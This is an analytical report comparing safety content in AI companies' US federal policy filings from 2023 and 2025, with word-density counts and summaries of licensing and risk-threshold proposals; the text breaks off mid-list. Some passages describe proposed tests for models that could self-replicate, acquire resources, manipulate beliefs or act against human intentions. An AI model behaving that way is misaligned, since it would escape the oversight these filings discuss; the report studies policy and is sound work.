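# The decline of safety content in AI companies' US policy submissions, 2023 to 2025

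## What are these filings, and which of them can be compared?

When a US federal agency wants outside advice before it settles a policy, it publishes a notice with a deadline for written responses, or filings. Anyone can respond, and companies routinely do. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have used these filings to tell the government what it should do about their technology.

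Two consultations matter most. In spring 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked how to hold AI developers accountable. In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked what President Trump's AI Action Plan should include. In its 2023 filing, OpenAI volunteered that developers of the most capable future models might need a license. In 2025 the big companies wrote about copyright, energy supply, export controls and a federal override of state AI laws, as the law firm Mintz reported in *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025).

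The companies may have stopped writing about safety, reframed it as national security, or answered different questions from a different government. Distinguishing between these explanations requires pairs of texts by the same company, written under roughly similar rules, and a fixed definition of safety.

### How a consultation works

NTIA published its notice in the Federal Register (2023), the government's daily journal, on April 13, with 34 numbered questions and a deadline of June 12. Commenters could skip questions and raise other matters. Agencies call a notice like this a request for comment or a request for information, and the difference doesn't matter here. Anyone may respond. OSTP's notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), invited universities, companies, industry groups, state, local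 and tribal governments and "any other interested parties", with one response per person or institution.

None of this is rulemaking, the procedure in which an agency drafts a binding regulation and must respond to significant objections. NTIA had no power to regulate AI companies. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research center at Utah State University, pointed out in its comment that the agency "cannot impose binding rules" and that any report it wrote would have only persuasive value. OSTP promised only to consider comments. So a filing commits nobody to anything. A company risked little by supporting oversight in 2023, which is a reason not to be too impressed that some did. But nothing in the procedure made it risky to say the same again in 2025.

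Nearly all of these filings are public. NTIA told commenters that it would generally post their text "without change" on Regulations.gov, the federal comment website. OSTP required each respondent to state that the document was "approved for public dissemination" and that the government could reuse its contents in the Action Plan without attribution, which in effect invited companies to supply draft language. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) coordination office, which collected the responses for OSTP, edited them lightly before publishing. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025), staff worked to remove proprietary, copyrighted and sensitive personal material. Some companies had already released their own filings by then.

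A filing states a company's official position, unlike a researcher's view or an executive's remark in an interview. In its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), NTIA told commenters to have the filing party or its legal representative sign and date the document, so someone with authority had to take responsibility for it. Although the public can read the filing, the company is writing for the government of the day.

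In 2025 that reader had made its wishes plain. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) presented the plan as a first step in "securing and advancing American AI dominance". The companies took the hint:

- OpenAI's filing is a letter from Lehane (2025), its chief global affairs officer, to Faisal D'Souza, the official whom the notice gave as its contact. A sentence from Trump's own executive order stands above the first line.
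- Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, began by strongly supporting the effort to strengthen American "dominance and leadership".
- Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) opens by welcoming the administration's goal.
- IBM (2025) "wholly supports" a sentence about American leadership that it copied from the notice and sent back to the people who wrote it.

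These openings are weak evidence of a real change. OpenAI was just as polite in 2023, when it welcomed NTIA's decision to talk about an "ecosystem" of accountability. Companies flatter whoever is asking, so stronger evidence has to come from what they describe and request later in the filings.

Companies also communicate with the government outside their filings. Lehane described the Trump administration as "incredibly accessible" in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, which suggests that plenty of conversation went on elsewhere. Companies can also submit through joint bodies. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) is a separate submission to the same consultation from a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded to work on the safe development of advanced models. The Forum started in July 2023, a month after NTIA's deadline,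 so a member company could leave technical safety to the Forum and use its own filing for other topics in 2025, but not in the NTIA round. There is no direct evidence that any company reasoned this way, but the possibility is a reason to be careful about inferring that a topic missing from a company's filing was also missing from its lobbying.

### The main rounds and the smaller ones

Four days after its deadline, NTIA (2023) announced that it had received roughly 1,447 comments. NTIA's resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), counts about 1,250 from individuals and 175 from organizations. Industry made up 48% of the organizations, or about 84 filings. Imbue, an AI company that had also filed a comment, sorted the whole docket by hand for *Where are the good policy ideas?* and reached nearly the same total, with 52 corporations and 31 industry groups, or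 83 in all. An NTIA employee read every comment.

OSTP's round ran for 37 days, from February 6 to March 15, 2025, compared with 60 for NTIA's, but it drew about seven times as many responses. Mintz reported 8,755 comments shortly after it closed. That count must have been incomplete, because NITRD later published 10,068 responses, even after removing duplicates and submissions that did not address the request. NITRD posted them on April 24, according to its *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

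OSTP capped responses at 15 pages in 12-point type in 2025, while NTIA's 2023 instructions set no limit. A company with 30 pages of material could submit all of it in 2023 but had to cut half in 2025. Raw totals of words about safety would therefore exaggerate a decline, and it is better to measure density (uses of a term per 1,000 words) or the share of a filing's text that deals with a subject. These measures don't remove the problem entirely, because a page limit also leads companies to cut whatever they consider least urgent, although what they cut first is also informative.

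Three smaller consultations fall around the main pair:

- OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) appeared on May 26, 2023, while NTIA's round was still open, and sought advice on a national AI strategy under President Biden.
- NTIA (2024) asked about models whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. It closed on March 27, 2024, and drew 362 comments by the count in the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*.
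- OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ran from September 26 to October 27, 2025, and asked which federal rules get in the way of AI.

OpenAI also answered the last two (OpenAI, 2024; OpenAI, 2025), so it has the most filings to compare. The smaller rounds are poor measures of safety content, though. OSTP, for example, asked for a list of burdensome regulations, so a company that didn't mention biological weapons was staying on topic.

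### What happened in between

The AI companies submitted their June 2023 filings while they were working out safety promises with Washington. In July, five weeks after NTIA's deadline, leading developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House that covered testing their models and sharing information with the government. OpenAI had already said in its NTIA filing that it saw a role for such commitments. On October 30 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, and in November the administration launched the AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Commerce Department.

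Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI and directed his advisers to write the Action Plan. That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that set off record losses in the shares of the American chipmaker Nvidia. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that one prominent Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". On February 11, five days after OSTP opened its consultation, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at an international summit in Paris. The four companies quoted above all sent their filings after that speech, so the people who drafted them knew what the administration thought of AI safety.

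Kraus gives good reasons not to attribute the whole change to the new administration. France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models by late 2023, more than a year before Trump returned, and the French AI startup Mistral strongly influenced that shift. Money was also a factor, because the companies had far more to lose from regulation in 2025 than in 2023. By mid-2025, OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue. A new president, a Chinese competitor and a business boom all arrived between the two main rounds of filings, so comparing those rounds can't separate their effects.

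The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, almost three months after the Action Plan consultation closed. People often cite the new name in connection with the decline in safety content, but it came too late to affect what companies wrote in March.

### What counts as safety content

Safety content is text about catastrophic risk, evaluations or oversight of AI developers, whatever words the company uses for them. Catastrophic risk means mass harm from advanced AI, either because people misuse it (to build a biological weapon, for example) or because a system acts against human intentions. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Oversight covers licensing, registration, outside audits and duties to report to the government.

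OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) describes dangerous-capability evaluations, which are tests for abilities that could cause serious harm, as "an increasingly important building block for accountability and governance". That sentence clearly counts as safety content. OpenAI's October 2025 filing argues that more capacity to power AI will "make our energy generation more efficient". Whatever the merits of that argument, it is not safety content.

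Sentences with misleading vocabulary are harder to classify. OpenAI also wrote in 2023 that its efforts to make its models "safe and reliable" begin before development starts. This sentence is excluded because it mentions no risk, test or overseer. A 2025 passage in which a company asks the government to test models for weapons-related abilities counts, even if the company files it under national security and never writes "safety". Without this rule, a change of label would look like a disappearance of safety content.

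One weakness of the definition is that NTIA's notice was about audits and assessments, so any company that stuck to the subject in 2023 would almost certainly have written about evaluations and oversight. Of the three subjects, catastrophic risk is probably the best guide to what a company wanted to raise on its own, so it makes sense to compare it separately across years.

The definition is also narrower than some people's idea of AI safety. It excludes privacy and misinformation unless the company is discussing testing or oversight. Kraus observes that some Republicans hear "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and a count that included those topics alongside bioweapons would partly measure that political dispute.

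### The companies that filed twice

Four companies responded in both main rounds: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and IBM. For 2023, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability* names the first three, and Imbue's analysis of the docket names all four. For 2025, the evidence is the companies' own filings. IBM responded on February 28, Anthropic on March 6, and OpenAI and Google on March 13.

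OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, so they would be expected to say the most about dangerous capabilities. IBM is a useful comparison because it sells AI mainly to other businesses. A change that also appears in IBM's filings would suggest a shift across the industry, while one confined to the other three would suggest something specific to frontier developers. Four pairs are far too few for statistical analysis, so each has to be read individually.

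Microsoft filed in 2023, and Imbue cites its comment on risk management, but no matching 2025 response has been confirmed, so it stays unpaired. Meta and Amazon are unpaired because their 2023 filings are unconfirmed. Imbue doesn't name either company among the 2023 filers, but it was giving examples rather than a complete list, and either may well have filed.

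## What did the companies say about catastrophic risk in 2023?

OpenAI's 2023 filing and Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* both described models that could cause large-scale harm, and both asked for new government powers over AI developers. Neither filing used the word "catastrophic" or mentioned biological weapons. Both used drier terms, such as "dangerous capabilities" and "autonomy", so a search for alarming vocabulary would miss most of what the companies wrote.

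These two companies were unusual, because most 2023 comments dealt with privacy, copyright, discrimination and unreliable software. Google submitted more than five times as many pages as OpenAI, but they seem to be mainly about which agencies should regulate which uses of AI.

### OpenAI's license for future models

According to Torres, in *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*, OpenAI's filing runs to six pages. Much of it describes what the company was already doing, and two sentences discuss the danger. OpenAI wrote that as models become more capable, the scale and severity of the risks also grow, particularly if a malicious person directs the model or if it is "not properly aligned with human values". This covers both kinds of catastrophic risk, misuse and misalignment, but OpenAI described no scenario, named no weapon or kind of attack, and didn't estimate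 how likely any of this was or when it might happen.

OpenAI planned to measure the danger, but in June 2023 its systematic testing for catastrophic risk was still mostly a plan. It said it was "exploring and building" dangerous-capability evaluations, from simple automated tests to intensive ones that human experts carry out. The automated tests it already had were for content moderation. OpenAI said they measured how readily a model would produce text on topics such as erotic content, hateful content and self-harm. It had also recruited outside experts to attack its models before release, a practice called red teaming, and it referred NTIA to its published system cards (documents on a system's behavior and risks) for the details.

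OpenAI was cautious about outside assessment. It wrote that independent assessments "may be increasingly valuable", but that nobody had settled who was qualified to do them, who would give the assessors the right incentives, or what standard a model should meet. OpenAI chose its own outside testers and did not offer to stop doing so. It said it was still considering its approach.

The boldest part of the filing comes at the end, where OpenAI supported registration and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.) The scheme is only a sketch, but it has a clear order:

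1. A developer planning a training run that it expects to produce a highly capable model tells the government about it. This is the registration part, and it mainly lets officials see what is coming.
2. If the planned model will probably be more capable than models "previously shown to be safe", the developer needs a license to create it.
3. To hold the license, the developer assesses the risks before releasing the model and adopts state-of-the-art security and safeguards.
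4. Computing providers, the companies that supply the chips and data centers, may need licenses as well.

OpenAI called the fourth step a potentially "powerful complementary tool for enforcement" but didn't explain further. It probably reasoned that a frontier training run needs so much computing power that a developer can't easily hide it from its computing provider. A provider that could lose its license would have reason to turn away unlicensed customers. OpenAI compared the idea to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

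The second step matters most. It would exempt existing models that someone had shown to be safe, and the bar would rise each time a more capable model was shown to be safe. The government would also have to judge a model before it existed, by predicting its abilities. Elsewhere in the filing, OpenAI suggested that the scale of computing resources, which officials could measure, could help define which developers face extra duties. OpenAI did not say who would issue licenses, what would count as showing that a model is safe, or what would happen to a developer who went ahead without permission.

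The filing also named no agency. The Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had both called for a new national agency, but OpenAI's proposal came from its chief executive, Sam Altman, in testimony to Congress in May.

OpenAI directly stated its support for licensing requirements, but nearly everything after that sentence is conditional, with phrases such as "could be required" and "could be appropriate to consider." For its current products, it preferred voluntary commitments. It is easy to support a rule for products you don't sell yet, and a license can also keep smaller rivals out. The Washington Examiner reported this second objection at the time, along with the worry that licensing would hold back open-source developers. OpenAI anticipated the objection by asking for narrow rules that would let everyone compete fairly. Self-interest may well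 explain some of OpenAI's enthusiasm, but if the company had only wanted to look cooperative, it could have stopped at the voluntary commitments.

### Anthropic's risk threshold

Anthropic wrote 21 pages and was much more specific about what might go wrong and what the government should do. It proposed testing whether models can upload themselves to the internet and earn money, design weapons, or launch cyberattacks. To test for manipulation, it suggested measuring how far a model can shift the beliefs of a diverse sample of people on a topic. Since November 2022 the company had already been working with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, to find out whether its language model could "survive and spread", which means copying itself and acquiring resources without human help. The word "existential" appears only once in the filing, in a description of ARC's work.

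Anthropic wanted developers to tell the government about large training runs before starting them. As a provisional cutoff it proposed 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic steps that go into training a model. A developer above that line would register:

- the size and type of the model
- the total computing power and the expected completion date
- a safety plan and risk assessment
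- procedures for monitoring the run and halting it
- the responsible members of the team

The registry would be confidential and legally protected against disclosure and theft. Anthropic justified it by arguing that new abilities tend to emerge in new, larger models, and that some could become national security concerns before regulators had heard of the model. Anthropic listed stronger measures that the government "could also explore", including a registry of transfers of cutting-edge AI chips, remote or on-site monitoring, and tracking exports of the weights of models above some level of capability. It presented these as options rather than requests, but they go well beyond anything in OpenAI's filing.

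Registration only informs the government. The part of Anthropic's proposal that could stop a product is the risk threshold, which works as follows:

1. The government funds and takes part in developing tests for critical risks such as deception and autonomy, because good tests barely exist.
2. Further research establishes a risk threshold, a level of dangerous capability that calls for tighter control.
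3. The government makes it mandatory to test all models against that threshold.
4. If a model falls below it, existing safety standards are probably enough. Someone verifies that the developer complies with them, and the model goes out.
5. If a model exceeds it, and the safety assessments and mitigations are insufficient, deployment halts. The developer notifies regulators, oversight becomes much stricter, and nobody releases the model until they have determined suitable safeguards.

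Anthropic didn't say what happens to a model that exceeds the threshold but has adequate safeguards, though presumably the developer may release it. It also didn't say who decides whether safeguards are adequate, and that decision would settle most of the hard cases. The fifth step halts deployment but not training, so a dangerous model could remain on a company's servers, where someone might steal it. Anthropic recognized the problem of theft and separately recommended strict software security rules, including one requiring two people to approve access to model weights.

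Anthropic argued that regulators should look at what a model can do and not rely on model size or computing thresholds, which go out of date quickly. Its registry still starts at a computing threshold, but this is consistent with its argument because the registry applies before a model can be tested. At that stage, the planned amount of computing is one of the few things a regulator can see. Once training begins, regulators can use tests instead. Anthropic wanted audits during training, straight afterwards and again before deployment, and it described 10^26 FLOP as a rough proxy to use until better evaluations arrived.

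Anthropic also asked the government to make outside red teaming mandatory before the release of advanced systems. Either a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, would organize the testing, or researchers would get access to test the models themselves. Anthropic admitted that almost everyone who was good at red teaming worked for the AI companies, so the government would have to build up outside capacity before it could impose the rule.

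Anthropic's account of what auditors need is the most technical part of any of these filings. A model that fails at a dangerous task may succeed after fine-tuning, which is additional training on a small amount of relevant data. An auditor who tries a task once, with the same access as an ordinary customer, could approve a model that a determined criminal could make dangerous. Auditors therefore need to fine-tune the model themselves. But giving them the weights would risk leaks, so Anthropic was building an interface that would let ARC fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Auditors still depended heavily on company staff, who know best how to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic called this a conflict of interest and proposed staff exchanges between companies and auditing bodies, which seems a fairly weak remedy.

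Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic never proposed a license to train a model, but it asked for more in other respects. The duties OpenAI proposed would begin with some future generation of models, while Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their evaluation methods and results "in the near-term". Anthropic also called for whistleblower protections and a framework for reporting safety incidents, and it suggested that carefully written liability rules could penalize companies that failed to test properly.

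*Charting a path to AI accountability*, Anthropic's public post about the filing that same week, is worded slightly more gently. It changes "Require pre-registration" to "Establish pre-registration" and drops "top-down" from the description of the set of industry standards. These changes matter little, because the filing's detailed text also used "establish" and the heading about mandatory red teaming is identical in both.

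### Google and Microsoft on who should regulate

In its 33-page comment, Google instead proposed a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which NIST would advise the agencies that already oversee particular sectors, and those agencies would supervise AI within their own fields. For example, a medical regulator would handle medical AI. Google preferred this to a "Department of A.I.", a phrase the Washington Examiner quoted from the comment. The newspaper also pointed out the model's main weakness: NIST has no enforcement power and would need Congress to provide it.

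The disagreement is partly about which risks matter. Google's answer works well if the main worry is a biased hiring tool or a faulty diagnostic system, because the agencies that understand hiring or medicine are sensible supervisors, while a single AI regulator would have to learn every industry in the country. It leaves a gap if the worry is a model that copies itself across the internet, since no sector regulator is obviously responsible for that. Technical guidance from NIST might fill part of the gap, but only if the agencies followed it.

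According to Torres, Google supported some oversight, proposing that organizations deploying high-risk AI systems document them and undergo independent risk assessments. It also warned against treating all AI alike, since new rules might then hinder Search, Gmail, Maps and Translate, and it argued that even imperfect AI can improve a service. Google thus tied scrutiny to how a system was used and placed much of the duty on the deployer, while OpenAI and Anthropic tied it to what a model could do and placed the duty on the developer.

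Neither Torres nor Search Engine Journal reports any discussion of catastrophic risk in Google's comment. This suggests that the comment said little or nothing about it, but summaries can omit important points. Torres's summary of Microsoft's comment, for instance, omits its support for licensing, arguably the most important thing in it. The summaries of Google's 33-page comment could also have left out a paragraph about weapons or loss of control, but probably not a major theme.

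In its 16-page comment, Microsoft sided with OpenAI on licensing. One of its six recommendations was a legal framework built around the layers of the AI "tech stack": applications, the models underneath them, and the data centers underneath those. Microsoft wanted existing law to govern applications. For the lower layers, it proposed licensing both foundation models and infrastructure providers, as Search Engine Journal reported. This would have subjected its own cloud business to regulation, but Microsoft was well placed to comply, and smaller competitors might not have been. Its other proposals included a registry of high-risk systems and ways for users to tell when AI had generated something.

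Microsoft's support for licensing in its June NTIA filing appears to have been a considered position, because the company made similar proposals outside the NTIA round that year. In May, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Calls For New Agency To Oversee And License AI*, it endorsed Altman's idea of a new agency, noting that "not all actors are well-intentioned". In its July commitments, Microsoft (2023) promised to support a licensing regime for "highly capable models". In September its president, Brad Smith (2023), recommended to the Senate that Congress require "safety brakes" for highly capable models in critical infrastructure. He also wanted developers to know their customers, their cloud and their content.

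The press accounts by Torres, Search Engine Journal and the Washington Examiner did not discuss IBM's comment, so IBM's position on catastrophic risk in that round is unclear. Meta may not have filed a comment, since NTIA's report on the round took Meta's explanation of system cards from a company blog post.

### Most of the safety text was about ordinary harms

*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) gives the best view of how rarely commenters raised catastrophic risk across the whole docket. It lists roughly two dozen representative harms that commenters had raised. Most are harms like inaccurate outputs, discrimination, intimate images made without consent, excessive collection of personal data, and lost jobs. Only a couple come close to catastrophic risk: dangerous capabilities "falling into the hands of bad actors" and difficulty in keeping AI under reliable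 human control.

About 47% of individual commenters objected to AI companies training on copyrighted work without permission or payment, and more than 90% of the organizations mentioned privacy and data protection. Goodman doesn't give a figure for catastrophic risk, but she cites OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, three smaller companies, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety as examples of commenters who wanted extra scrutiny for highly capable models or high-risk systems. On dangerous-capability evaluations, she cites two more nonprofits, ARC and SaferAI. These six companies and three nonprofits are only examples, so others may have agreed, but the group looks small.

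Businesses that used AI without building frontier models had other concerns. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, told NTIA that chatbots should identify themselves and that a human should step in for significant decisions. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, argued that some existing rules already covered the technology. Goodman cites Google's comment on privacy, on the tension between transparency and security, and on whether a developer had excluded information such as gender or race from a system. These were reasonable topics for the comments, since NTIA had asked broadly for ways to show that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy."

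Even the companies that worried about catastrophe wrote a good deal about ordinary harms. OpenAI, for example, wrote about its usage policies and its tests for hateful content. Anthropic discussed a benchmark for social bias at some length, mostly to show how hard evaluation is. Seven PhD students and a professor had needed six months to build the benchmark, and other developers still had no working public version to run. Anthropic also pointed out that an automated test for toxic language can wrongly flag African American Vernacular English. Both Anthropic passages count as safety content because they are about evaluations, even though they don't discuss mass harm. A 2023 filing could therefore contain plenty of safety content and almost nothing about catastrophe, and Google's may be an example.

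After sorting the docket, Imbue complained that most AI policy proposals were "rarely matched to the harms they ought to prevent". That seems a fair criticism of general calls for audits or transparency, since it is often unclear what the auditor should look for. It is less fair to Anthropic, whose test of whether a model can copy itself and earn money is aimed at an obvious harm, even if that harm was speculative in 2023.

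### Complaints about burden were already there

None of the frontier developers welcomed regulation without conditions. Anthropic opposed any immediate requirement that models be fully interpretable, meaning that people can explain how the models reach their outputs, because no developer could comply. It warned that audits could expose trade secrets to competitors and foreign governments, and that holding developers liable for every misuse of a general-purpose model would discourage innovation. It also advised against fixed accountability standards while the science of evaluation was so new. That advice fits awkwardly with its request for a mandatory threshold, although Anthropic wanted the threshold introduced only after research had improved.

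Smaller businesses worried more about cost. Splyt, which sells ride-booking services to other businesses, sent NTIA a one-page note reminding it that heavy rules slow startups down and that penalties hit them hard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the largest American business lobby, wanted regulation to fill gaps in existing law. Several other groups asked for "sandboxes", in which companies could test new AI products under supervision with some protection from penalties.

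Anthropic also warned that "a patchwork of competing certifications" would hinder global progress. Companies used much the same language against US state laws in 2025, but Anthropic was referring to differences between countries. It cited an early draft of the European Union's AI Act that would have required developers to use only EU data for products sold in the EU, and it proposed that the United States agree on common safety standards with the EU and other allies. Trade groups came closest to the later argument, but they were writing about privacy. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, told NTIA that the country needed a federal privacy law to end fragmentation, and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted one to align compliance across the nation.

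## How much did safety text shrink, and at which companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic both cut their safety text sharply between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's use of the word "safety" fell from about four times per 1,000 words to about 0.5, and Anthropic's fell from about five to just under one. The share of text about safety, whether or not it used the word, fell from about half to about 3% in OpenAI's submissions and from roughly 65% to 20% in Anthropic's.

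Google and IBM also filed in both rounds, but neither has a 2023 word count because the source for their 2023 filings is a press summary, not the full text. Google's safety text almost certainly shrank too, but by an unknown amount.

### Two published measures of the 2025 filings

The technology newsletter Platformer was the first to count uses of the word "safety" in the submissions, within days of the March 2025 deadline. According to its article *America crafts an AI action plan*, the word appeared just once in the submissions from OpenAI and Google and not at all in Meta's. It appeared in Anthropic's only in connection with the AI Safety Institute.

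Platformer's figure for OpenAI is wrong, because OpenAI (2025) used the word "safety" three times. One use is in the name of the AI Safety Institute, which the company suggested "reimagining". The other two are in a bullet point about selling American AI abroad, where OpenAI asks the government to represent American companies in "safety and security standards bodies" and to encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth safety and security policies". Platformer may have skipped the institute's name and counted the bullet point as one use, but it didn't explain its method.

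The other two figures that can be checked are roughly right. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) contains the word "safety" once, in the phrase "safety benchmarks". Anthropic (2025) used it three times, twice in the names of government institutes and once in a footnote naming the *International AI Safety Report*. Platformer missed only the footnote.

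That month, another newsletter, Transformer, gave a different impression of the same Anthropic filing. Its *What AI companies want from Trump* described Anthropic as "emphasizing the risks" and encouraging the government to do something about them, "though nothing particularly stringent". Both newsletters were right, because Anthropic wrote about biological weapons and government testing of AI models but almost never used the word "safety". A word count therefore needs to be paired with a measure of what the text is about.

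The most ambitious published measure comes from *The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) of Harvard Kennedy School. They read 45 responses closely and used a language model to sort all 10,068 that NITRD had published. For each response, the model identified the sender, placed it in Big Tech, Small Tech or civil society, and assigned a primary and a secondary "worldview". The six options were "safety advocate", "national security hawk", and supporters of fast development with few rules, of ethical or "responsible" AI, of open-source models, and of AI that serves the public.

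The model also flagged 485 responses as too vague or unserious to use, such as "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" That left 9,583, of which 9,318 came from civil society, 249 from Small Tech and 16 from Big Tech. The researchers concluded that the industry largely failed to advocate for safety, with Anthropic a notable exception.

The researchers checked the sorting by running two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and comparing the results. The models agreed on about 99% of institution types and about 85% of worldviews. The researchers then chose Gemini, which was much cheaper, and rewrote the instructions to deal with overlapping categories. The 85% therefore applies to an earlier version of the instructions, and the paper gives no equivalent figure for the final one. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake. If the 15% disagreement applied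 equally to Big Tech, the models would have differed on two or three of the 16 companies, which is a lot when the finding is that one company stands out.

The bigger problem is in the instructions. The researchers told the model to classify a response as "National Security Hawk" if it emphasized American AI leadership in the context of international competition, including a global AI race and export controls. Their list of phrases typical of hawks included "emerging threats" and "safety act for AI", and "containment" was on the lists for both hawks and safety advocates. Nearly every large company in 2025 wrote about American leadership. If a company asked the government to test AI models for weapons-related abilities and gave competition with China as its reason, the model would probably have assigned "hawk" as one of the company's two labels before considering safety.

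The instructions still allowed a safety label in such cases. They told the model to look past key phrases to the writer's underlying priorities, and the model could still assign a second label. In their discussion, Carvão and colleagues put Anthropic in both the safety advocate and responsible AI camps. But they reserved "safety advocate" for people who put long-term and catastrophic risk first, and they listed "human oversight" and "regulatory frameworks" as signs of the responsible AI camp. Much of what counts as safety content under a broader definition would therefore have been labeled responsible AI.

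Their close reading of the 45 responses is more useful than the labels because it quotes companies whose filings got little press coverage. Even so, the quotations need checking. The researchers quoted Anthropic as warning that the theft of one frontier model could "collapse the export control regime", but its published filing made the milder claim that a theft could "significantly harm" the regime. They also counted Intel as a safety advocate, largely because it promoted chip security features, which protect data and have little to do with what a model can do.

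Neither Platformer nor the Harvard team looked at filings from 2023. Without them, a low figure for 2025 could mean either that companies had stopped writing about safety or that they had never written much about it.

### Counting "safety" in both years

Anyone with the documents can repeat the count by following these rules:

1. Count every use of "safety", including compounds such as "safety-critical". Ignore "safe", "safely" and "safeguard".
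2. Leave out web addresses, page numbers and letterheads, but keep headings and footnotes.
3. Divide the number of uses by the total number of words and multiply by 1,000. The result is the density.

OpenAI used the word nine times in its 2023 comment, which runs to about 2,250 words. It referred to its "safety practices", a "safety-focused approach", the "safety profile" of its models, "safety oriented risks", research that might "improve safety", risks to "public safety" and "safety-critical" industries. The remaining two uses are in the phrase "trust and safety", the industry's name for work on abusive content and behavior. The density is:

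9 ÷ 2,250 × 1,000 = 4.0

The 2025 filing is about 5,500 words long and has the three uses described above:

3 ÷ 5,500 × 1,000 = 0.5

That is a fall of about 86%. The word totals are approximate, but an error of 5% in either would barely move the result.

The count could reasonably exclude "trust and safety", which is mostly about ordinary harms. It could just as reasonably exclude the names of institutes and reports, because a company that mentions the AI Safety Institute may only be discussing how to reorganize the government. With both exclusions, OpenAI's count falls from seven uses to two, or from 3.1 per 1,000 words to 0.4, which is about the same drop as without them.

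Counting "safe" and "safely" as well as "safety" makes the fall look smaller, from 11 uses in 2023 to 6 in 2025. But the 2025 count then includes a line about governments using AI to keep their people "safe, prosperous, and free" and another about federal agencies deploying AI tools safely and quickly, neither of which is about dangerous models. Counting only "safety" gives a better picture, though it is still imperfect, because of the nine uses in 2023, only "public safety" refers directly to the catastrophic risks that led OpenAI to support licensing.

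A company could drop the word "safety" and still write about danger, so "risk" is a useful check. OpenAI used "risk" or "risks" 17 times in 2023 (7.6 per 1,000 words) and 15 times in 2025 (2.7 per 1,000). The meaning changed even more than the frequency. Nearly all the 2023 uses were about what AI systems might do, compared with only three of the 15 in 2025. The others are about Chinese models, stolen intellectual property, smuggled chips, supply chains, state laws that risk "bogging down innovation", copyright disputes that put "pro-innovation principles" at risk, and a federal program with "Risk" in its name.

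OpenAI used the term "red teaming" or a close variant nine times in 2023, and Anthropic used it about 20 times. Neither company used it in 2025, nor did Google.

### Anthropic's messy text

Anthropic's 2023 comment used "safety" 35 times in about 7,000 words, or about 5.0 times per 1,000 words. The text extracted from the PDF runs hundreds of neighboring words together, as in "languagemodels" or "ourmodel's", so the total above was counted after separating them. A program that counts words by the spaces between them will undercount the words and overstate the density.

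About 400 of those 7,000 words are NTIA's questions, which Anthropic copied into its comment as headings. The questions never use "safety", so leaving them out would raise the density to about 5.3. Anthropic also set out its main recommendations in a summary and then repeated them in its answers, so several sentences count twice. Removing the repeats would leave about 30 uses of "safety" and lower the density. These corrections are small and partly cancel out, so 5.0 is a fair figure.

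Anthropic's 2025 filing uses "safety" three times in about 3,400 words, each time in a name. That is 0.9 uses per 1,000 words, about 82% lower than in 2023. Anthropic also removed the word from its description of itself, which changed from "an AI safety and research company" in 2023 to "a leading frontier AI model developer" in 2025. In both years it said it was working to build reliable, interpretable and steerable systems.

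Google used the word once in about 3,500 words, for a density of 0.3.

The 2025 counts are so small that the differences between the three companies mean very little. One more sentence about safety benchmarks would have doubled Google's density. The drop since 2023 is much too large to dismiss in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic each used "safety" three times in their 2025 filings. At their 2023 rates, OpenAI would have used it about 22 times and Anthropic about 17 times.

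The 15-page limit in the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) doesn't explain the drop either. OpenAI filled all 15 pages, but its 2023 comment was only about six pages long, and it used the extra space for other subjects. Anthropic went from 21 pages to 10 and Google stopped at 12, so both had room to say more about safety.

### How much of the text was about safety

The second measure counts every word in paragraphs and bullet points whose main subject is catastrophic risk, evaluations or oversight of AI developers, regardless of vocabulary. It excludes passages that only ask the government to remove or prevent oversight, because otherwise a company could raise its score by complaining about regulation.

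In OpenAI's 2023 comment, about 1,150 words qualify, or roughly half the text:

- about 390 words on red teaming and automated tests
- about 160 on dangerous capabilities
- about 240 on independent assessments
- about 245 on registration and licensing
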